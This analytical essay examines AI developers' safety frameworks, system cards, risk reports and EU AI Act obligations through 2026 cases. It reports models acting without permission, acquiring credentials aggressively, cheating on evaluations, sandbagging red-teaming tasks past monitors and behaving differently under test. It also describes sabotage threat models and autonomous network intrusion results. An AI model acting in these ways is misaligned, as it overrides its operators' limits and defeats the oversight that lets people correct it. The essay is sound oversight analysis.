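Anthropic's record on this test is not good. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy, explaining that it wanted to restructure it before reaching the higher levels. In its defence, Anthropic pointed out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the missing safeguards so that they were easy to meet, which would have looked more consistent but been less honest.

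The old promise also had some value. Anthropic says it led the company to develop better classifiers against biological misuse. The company also applied the ASL-3 safeguards when it could have used the ambiguous evidence as an excuse to wait. Still, this shows only that Anthropic kept the promise when it could afford to, since it describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable.

OpenAI has also loosened its commitments. It had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 update, OpenAI would consider releasing a "high" risk model after taking appropriate steps, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released something similar. A less careful company could therefore, in effect, loosen OpenAI's rules by releasing such a model first.

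*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the same update, calls the new structure more sensible but objects that OpenAI did not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. "Sufficient" safeguards could mean that the company is 60% confident or 99.9% confident. Both would fit the text, though 60% would be reckless for a disaster that could kill thousands of people.

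Companies need to be able to change their frameworks, since a rule written in 2023 may be useless or even harmful for a 2026 model. A waiting period could make changes more credible. Under such a system, a company could strengthen a rule immediately but would have to wait a year before weakening one, unless an independent reviewer agreed that the old rule no longer made sense. Anthropic's policy has no such delay. The board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

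### The threshold Anthropic expected to meet

In November 2026, outsiders had an unusually good chance to see what happens when a company nears a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise than most. Under it, progress has doubled when one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the normal rate. If effective scale (computing power times algorithmic efficiency) normally grows 9-fold in a year, it grows 81-fold (9²) in a year of doubled progress.

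This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose the normal ninefold increase comes from three times more computing power and three times better algorithms. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold for an 81-fold increase. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if the company can't run more of them, and progress depends equally on labour and experiments, researchers have to get 3², or 9, times as much done.

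*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a similar model and estimates that researchers must have become about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Version 3's original wording was ambiguous, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the threshold meant overall progress. If Anthropic had chosen productivity instead, it would probably have crossed the threshold long before November.

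Anthropic narrowed the threshold again in July, so that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross it, even if that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company said it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. That may well be true, but the definition was still changing as the company approached the threshold.

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic told the public that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to a confidential version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of Anthropic's figures. If the normal rate of growth is 9 times a year, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76 times a year, compared with 81 for a factor of two. The public statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the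 factor was so close to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it "plausible" in the confidential version that the factor was above two.

People who looked at the same threshold came to different conclusions:

- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
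- Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, as Zinner reports.
- Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment or see the confidential evidence, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it.

The disagreement is understandable because the measurement is very uncertain. In METR's main analysis, scores on an index that combines many tests rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. A threshold of two falls in the middle of these ranges, so even experts with access to internal data could not settle the question.

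METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason, because publishing such information could increase the risk that the threshold addresses. But the redactions leave the public with much less evidence, so it has to rely on METR's judgment.

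On November 2, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, it amended the prospectus again to say it had decided that the threshold was met. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Anthropic seems to have made the disclosure because it could be liable to investors, since its safety policy alone had not yet led it to do so.

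The company based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows this, and the approach makes sense because a company that waits for tests to show that progress has doubled will act months after the research that caused the doubling.

However, an expectation is hard to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It could have forecast how much its index scores would rise by November 2027, which anyone with the scores could then have checked.

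It is also unclear what the decision obliges Anthropic to do. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of its AI development, have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models, undertake ambitious security projects, and systematically test its models' alignment. But some of the strictest rules, including the conditional promise to delay, apply to "highly capable" models, those that have crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. The company can therefore have met the threshold without having a model that triggers those rules. It told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

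On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had made clear in April that it could pause even when the policy did not require it. Critics of version 3 might not have expected the pause, which is evidence that a company can act more cautiously than its written promises require.

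A pause in releases is a much smaller commitment than the pause in development that Anthropic promised in 2023. In the essay that announced it, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he argued for slowing down. The danger behind this threshold comes largely from models used inside the company to help build their successors. Pausing releases does little to reduce that danger unless the company also restricts its own use of those models.

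### Grades from outside

In 2025, researchers graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The most common omissions included a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear threshold for pausing development.

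The exact percentages depend on how the researchers weighted the criteria. The standard is also demanding, because AI developers have no record of how their models fail that is comparable to the decades of data nuclear plant operators have on pumps and valves. The comparison with the best existing practice avoids this problem, because another AI company has already shown that each practice is possible. Even the best-scoring company could have raised its score from 35% to 52% by adopting its competitors' practices.

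The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is broader, with outside experts grading companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In the July edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade and came first in five areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Three companies failed: xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, which came last.

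xAI's failing grade shows that publishing numerical limits does not guarantee a good assessment, although the grade covers much more than its framework. Anthropic's first place is also only a relative result. It came five months after the company had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause, and a company can lead a ranking while falling well short of what its own policy recommends for the industry.

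These grades mainly reward companies for having good policies and practices, and it is harder to find out whether a company has kept its promises. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures and not whether the safeguards work. Anthropic also publishes non-binding goals with deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one from February 2026, which was to find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This goal is much easier to test than most promises in the frameworks, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

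## System cards and risk reports: claims about existing models

A company that has promised safeguards for dangerous models must decide which of its models are dangerous. It explains that decision in the system card it publishes with a new model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together. These documents describe existing models, so an outsider with enough access could test many of their claims.

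### From test scores to a release

OpenAI came to opposite conclusions about cyberattacks for models it released in July and September 2026, so its system cards show how a company makes that judgement.

A company first tests the model's capabilities by giving it dangerous tasks or harmless stand-ins for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that the company's July models could find vulnerabilities and produce parts of exploits (methods of taking advantage of a flaw), but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves. These findings are measurements, and another team could repeat the tests and get a different result.

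A score is hard to interpret alone, so testers compare it with the results of human experts or earlier models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* contains these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
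| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On a separate set of tests that require a complete attack, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Astra was clearly better at hacking, but it is harder to say how much more dangerous it was. The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Either the difficulty labels don't reliably show how difficult a challenge is for a model, or there were too few challenges to measure differences of a few percentage points.

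The company must then decide whether these scores amount to a dangerous level of ability. On August 6, OpenAI concluded from its own test results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, which it confirmed on September 1. OpenAI defines that level in words and sets no qualifying score, so two experts could look at Irregular's 39% on hard challenges and 0% on elite ones and disagree about whether Astra had reached it.

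The company also tests its safeguards. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse the model and how, and jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's refusals. Jailbreak tests are measurements too, but only of the tricks that testers have thought of. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguards that had passed every test before then might have failed one afterwards.

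Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. OpenAI concluded in the GPT-5.6 card that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Whether they do so "sufficiently" depends on how much risk is acceptable, which testing can't determine. For example, if 1,000 people a year tried to use a model for a serious attack, the safeguards stopped 99% of them, and one in a hundred of those who got through did $1 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 million a year.

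- People who get through: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a year
- Billion-dollar attacks: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years

Only the 99% figure could come from a test of the safeguards. The company has to guess the other numbers and then decide whether one such attack every ten years is acceptable.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after confirming that it was Critical. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections. The case for releasing Astra therefore depended almost entirely on those protections, since OpenAI no longer claimed that the model lacked the dangerous ability.

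Readers may have trouble finding a system card's discussion of the most serious risks. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that chapter begins on page 71, after chapters on subjects such as health advice and factual errors. OpenAI moved the material close to the front in its next card. System cards also have their own boilerplate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a card has to include many things "in case something goes wrong", that these look exactly as one would expect, and that he tried to skip them.

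### An outside test of the "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated the Astra models itself, but its rating can now be compared with an outside result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier tests, but it left none in this one.

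| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. No human helped the models in any run.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that Astra usually succeeds against this network. A model that succeeded only 75% of the time would have about a 3% chance of succeeding in all twelve. But AISI ran every attempt on the same network, so Astra might get into Zero Energy every time and still fail against most other companies of the same size.

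A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in either of two ways. The first involves exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and a test on a single network provides little evidence about that ability. The second is to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the rating, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that those results are relevant mainly to the second criterion.

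AISI also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that Astra can take over a network from the inside than that it can break in from the outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the test.

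The test also differed from a real attack in other ways. No security team was watching, so AISI could not tell whether one would have detected the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways to break in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test does not show the most a model can do.

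AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure the model's ability, but it doesn't test OpenAI's claim that the safeguards work. When OpenAI called the model Critical, it was admitting a danger, which a company has little reason to exaggerate. It has a much stronger reason to exaggerate how well its safeguards work. In an equally careful test of the safeguards, a skilled team would spend several weeks trying to get around them while they were switched on.

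GPT-5.6 Sol's failure gives some support to OpenAI's claim in July that the model was below Critical. However, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Google

AISI has so far run only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it expects to test other developers' models, so its results can't yet be used to compare Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks with that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. The best earlier result for an Anthropic model came in April, when AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, getting through 22 of the 32 steps on average. The simulated network was small and weakly defended,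 and AISI had planted a way in, so this 30% success rate is not comparable to Astra's 100%. Mythos 5.2 is also much newer than Mythos Preview.

Companies' own scores are also hard to compare, because each company can choose which tests to run, how many attempts a model gets and how much computing power it may use. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to advance. If one company stops its model after an hour and another lets it run for two days, the second model may look more dangerous only because its developer tested it more thoroughly.

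The companies also release dangerous abilities in different ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra protections against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI similarly reserves a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals for approved security users. A company that does this needs to justify both releases, because the tests that support selling the restricted version provide little evidence about whether the approved users are trustworthy.

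Even the list of dangers differs between companies. OpenAI rates cybersecurity as a separate category. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assessed four threats, and cyberattacks by criminals or governments were not among them. Someone who read only that report could think such attacks were a minor danger. Eight months later, Anthropic told investors that criminals had already carried out high-profile attacks with the help of AI.

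### Anthropic's risk report of February 2026

The February report was the first Anthropic published under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It goes further than a system card in some ways. In it, Anthropic considers all its models, including those it uses only internally, and weighs their abilities against its safeguards and security. The main model assessed was Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable.

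| Threat | Main reason for the rating | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Opus 4.6 shows no sign of dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and Anthropic monitors it | "very low but not negligible" |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Opus 4.6 is far from fully automating the work | "very low" |
| People with limited resources get known types of chemical or biological weapon | safeguards on Opus 4.6; less knowledge in Claude Sonnet 4, which has weaker safeguards | "very low but not negligible" |
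| Better-resourced groups develop new types of chemical or biological weapon | Opus 4.6 cannot yet help them enough | "low", with "substantial uncertainty" |

The reasons in the middle column can fail in different ways. "The model can't do it" stops being true when a better model arrives, and Anthropic releases new models every few months. "The safeguards will stop it" can stop being true as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak, so Anthropic watches for widely available jailbreaks and pays outsiders to find flaws.

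Anthropic makes its most detailed argument about sabotage, which it defines as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research or hide a weakness in important code. Anthropic considers eight ways a model could do this, including poisoning its successors' training data and interfering with decisions in a major government.

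Anthropic bases part of its argument on experience with earlier Claude models. Organisations had used them widely, including for important work, without seeing signs that the models were consistently pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic expected Opus 4.6 to behave like its predecessor, Opus 4.5, because the two models were similar. The company admits that it cannot extend this reasoning to every future model. It also admits that a misaligned model could in principle behave well for months to avoid getting caught, though it considers this very unlikely in current models.

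Anthropic also checked whether its training rewarded power-seeking by asking Opus 4.5 to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage this. No environment scored above 18, excluding a few where the scoring failed to run. The scale has no outside reference point, so it is unclear what a score of 18 means. The scores that helped to clear this newer model also came from an older Claude model. If Opus 4.5 had a blind spot about power-seeking, this check would probably not reveal it.

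Anthropic has also deliberately tried to create misaligned models. In one experiment, it used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden goal, and still needed intensive further training to stop the model from readily confessing. This suggests that a small accident in training is unlikely to produce a model that lies skilfully. But Anthropic did most of this work on weaker models than Opus 4.6.

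The company then tested Opus 4.6 itself. It found no dangerous, consistent goals, but it found a lot of bad behaviour. The model sometimes sent emails without permission, and it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to computer systems. When it operated a computer through the screen, it sometimes knowingly helped in small ways with efforts to develop chemical weapons. It was also much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when testers told it to.

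Anthropic attributes most of these failures to overeagerness to complete tasks, which explains them better than a secret plan does. The most worrying finding, though mild, came from Vending-Bench 2, an evaluation that was not designed to measure alignment. The model behaved in a way that Anthropic would not have anticipated from its main alignment tests, so those tests must have gaps, and nobody knows how large they are.

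### What "very low" might mean

The report's summary gives no percentages for Anthropic's four ratings. The UN's climate panel, by comparison, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as at most 1%. Without a scale like this, one reader might take "very low" to mean 3% and another 0.003%.

The sabotage argument has several layers, so it could be quite easy to turn into a rough estimate. With invented numbers:

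- chance that the model has dangerous goals: 5%
- chance that Anthropic's tests miss them: 20%
- chance that monitoring and security then fail to stop it: 10%

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.1%. But a model that can fool the tests is probably good at fooling the monitors too. If the monitors would miss such a model 60% of the time instead of 10%, the total rises to 0.6%. "Very low" could describe either result, although the second is six times the first. Publishing the estimate for each step, even as a range, would let critics see which number to dispute.

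The size of the catastrophe matters as well. In this report, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and explicitly does not use California's definition. An accident that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under that definition but would probably fall outside Anthropic's ratings. Even a very low risk of extinction can be unacceptable, because a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives.

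Anthropic nevertheless concludes that its development and release of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test", mainly because staying in business lets it do beneficial things. This is the broadest judgement in the report and the one least based on measurement. The company does not measure the benefits and risks in a common unit, and the people who would bear the risks had no part in the decision.

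Anthropic writes in the report that serious sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do. The likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. This statement is unusually useful because it gives a condition, and outsiders could track how close Anthropic is to meeting it if the company published how much of its models' work people review. By October, Anthropic was telling investors that models wrote a large and growing share of its code.

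Anthropic redacted an entire appendix from the public version of the report, including its title, so readers cannot tell what it covers. The next appendix describes how the company protects its models from theft, so the redacted one may also concern security, where secrecy would make sense, but this is only a guess. Anthropic could have named the subject and the type of harm that publication might cause without revealing the contents.

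Anthropic planned to publish a new risk report every three to six months, and its August report came at the end of that range. It again rated the catastrophic risk as low, and METR agreed, but by November Anthropic had decided that it had met its threshold for automated research. The February rating of "very low" may still have been right, because it described the risk at the time and doubling the pace of progress is easier than fully automating research. But the rating would have been badly out of date for anyone still relying on it a year later.

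### Tests that stop working

A test stops being useful when every new model passes it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* explains that the company introduced harder tests of forbidden content partly because the old ones had become "relatively saturated". Anthropic expected to need new tests of automated research for the same reason. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI can still compare how long models take and what they cost, but it can no longer use the success rate to tell GPT-6.2 Astra from a model twice as capable.

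Saturation makes a high score uninformative. Other problems can make a score too high or too low. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can get credit for a task it could not do properly, so its developer may overestimate it. If a model holds back, its developer may underestimate it. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model did this on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Holding back is the more dangerous problem, because it can make a model look safer than it is, and a company in a hurry has little reason to investigate a low score.

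Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was about as likely as Opus 4.5 to reason openly about whether it was in a test, and that this had a "moderate effect" on its behaviour, mainly on whether it cooperated with misuse. The company did not think this hid important problems, because it had improved its tests and could also look inside the model and observe real use. Those are good additional checks, but a company can count only the cases in which a model reasons openly about testing. A model that had learned not to mention the test would look the same in that count as one that hadn't noticed it.

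Making tests more realistic is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Late cards and their authors

A system card is most useful when a model comes out, since that is when customers decide whether to use it. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, about six weeks later.

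Six weeks is a large part of a model's useful life. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card 75 days after its GPT-6 Astra card. If the earlier card had been six weeks late, people would have used GPT-6 Astra without one for more than half the time before its successor arrived. Labeling a release "experimental" doesn't help much either, because people can misuse a model whatever its developer calls the release.

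Companies can also change a card after publishing it. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several errors, including figures that named the wrong model, and listed the corrections at the front. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also includes a change log. Without these lists, a company could quietly remove a claim that had turned out to be false.

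The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had added new criteria and included companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the companies scored in both years became more secretive. The index also covers much more than catastrophic risk. IBM does not build the most capable models, so the public learns little about the most dangerous ones from its disclosures.

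The main weakness of system cards is that the company under review writes them. It chooses the tests, decides which results to include and interprets them, usually just before a release it hopes to profit from. Outside evaluators reduce the problem but do not remove it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card includes alignment evaluations by two outside organizations, AISI and Apollo Research, but these take up about two pages in total, in a document whose chapter on the most serious risks begins on page 71.

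Employees can see more than any of these evaluators. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

Robinson was well placed to know how OpenAI turned test results into published claims, so his resignation is a reason to read its system cards more sceptically. But his criticism of the company's culture does not show that any card is false. He did not name a result that OpenAI left out, and OpenAI's reply did not name a release that it had delayed, so outsiders have nothing specific to check. OpenAI could still let an independent reviewer compare all its internal results with the cards it published.

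## What the EU AI Act makes companies document

The EU AI Act lets the AI Office, a regulator, demand internal test results that OpenAI and its competitors leave out of their system cards. The office also receives safety frameworks, reports on individual models and reports of serious incidents. It can therefore learn much more than the public, although companies still choose how precise to be about the worst risks.

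### Which models the strictest rules cover

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, could spread widely and would significantly affect the EU market. It can involve harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the EU's sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage.

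According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model has systemic risk if it is advanced enough or if the Commission designates it as having such risk. The law presumes that a model is advanced enough if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that the law firm Taylor Wessing traces to Article 51. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company whose model exceeds it can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

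Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model can be better at hacking than a large one. But a developer can estimate a model's computing power before running any safety tests, and so cannot avoid the rules by testing badly.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office, and to give information to companies that build products on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

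Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article doesn't specify what a good risk assessment looks like, so the details come mostly from the Code of Practice.

### Signing the Code of Practice, or not

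Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Of its three chapters, only the one on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with systemic risk.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that build the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter and criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

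A company can sign the safety chapter without having a strong safety framework. xAI signed it in the same summer that it published a framework allowing its models to lie in almost half of test cases.

Under Article 55, companies that have models with systemic risk and refuse to sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta, for example, could submit its own framework and test results and argue that they achieve the same thing as the Code. This would give it more freedom but less certainty. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", but the exact deadlines come from the Code. A company that hasn't signed could therefore argue that ten days was quick enough where a signatory would have had five.

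Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. CSET says that signing brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a company following the Code complies with the Act. That is probably too strong. Article 53 reserves this presumption for companies that meet official European standards, and the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

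### From the framework to the incident report

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. It must finish this at least two weeks before the model reaches the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must include a forecast of when the company will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must explain its assumptions.

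In November 2026, Anthropic told investors about its threshold for automated research but gave them no estimate with dates. If it treats that threshold as a risk tier under the Code, the AI Office should already have had such an estimate by then.

Companies must also check at least once a year whether they have followed their frameworks, and record each lapse and the reason for it. The Code does not explicitly require them to send this review to the AI Office, so the office may have to ask for it.

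The second document is the Model Report, due by the time a company puts a model on the market. The company may redact it only where national security law requires. The report must cover how the company built the model, which risks it found, what safeguards it uses and why it decided to go ahead. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards and describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

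The company must also include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each test. This makes it harder to show only flattering examples. If a model cheated in 20% of runs, five samples would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of including at least one case of cheating. If it cheated in only 2% of runs, the chance would be less than 10%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 150 would raise that chance to about 95%.

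If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must first send an interim version explaining why the risks are acceptable. The maximum delay, three weeks, is about as long as the public waited for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

The biggest gap is for models that a company uses but does not sell. If Anthropic built a stronger model during its pause in releases and used it only for its own research, the Code would not require a Model Report until the model reached the market. Anthropic would still have to run lighter tests during development and account for the model in its framework. But the AI Office would not automatically receive the full case that the model was safe to use, even though a flawed model could affect its successors.

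Companies must update a Model Report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a large improvement in the model. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months. They can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if it is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. Each update must include a list of changes.

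The deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the type of harm:

| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out | within 5 days |
| Death of a person | within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | within 15 days |

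A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. This is probably because an attack may still be spreading, so a quick warning can protect others, while it can take longer to work out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

The first report must identify the victims, the model, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

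A company must report an incident once it reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even without proof. But the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the involvement. A company that notices a breach on the first day has to report it by the sixth, while one whose monitoring misses the breach for six weeks can report it 47 days after it happened and still meet the five-day deadline. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to look for incidents, including in media and police reports, but it does not set a maximum time for finding them.

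### How precise companies have to be

The Code is strongest where it requires companies to explain what would prove them wrong. In a Model Report, a company must explain in detail why it accepts the remaining risk and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For example, a company might write that it can safely sell a model because its classifiers stop 99% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, and that selling it would no longer be safe if outside testers got past the classifiers in more than 2% of attempts. Few statements in the prospectuses or system cards are as concrete, quantified and falsifiable as this would be.

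The company could also write that its justification would fail "if our safeguards became significantly less effective". That condition would be boilerplate, and no one could show when it had been met. The Code doesn't explicitly rule out such answers, so whether companies can rely on them depends largely on whether the AI Office sends them back.

Risk tiers correspond to the capability thresholds in companies' frameworks, but the rules for them are stricter than most companies' own. Companies must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and each set of tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. If OpenAI uses the levels in its *Preparedness Framework* for the AI Office, it needs to define a new cybersecurity level above "Critical", because Astra has already reached that level.

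The requirement to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk sounds like the solution to the missing numbers in Anthropic's prospectus. However, Samwald and colleagues allow estimates in words. Their examples range from a single label, such as "moderate", to a table of percentages and damage in euros. The two are very different in practice:

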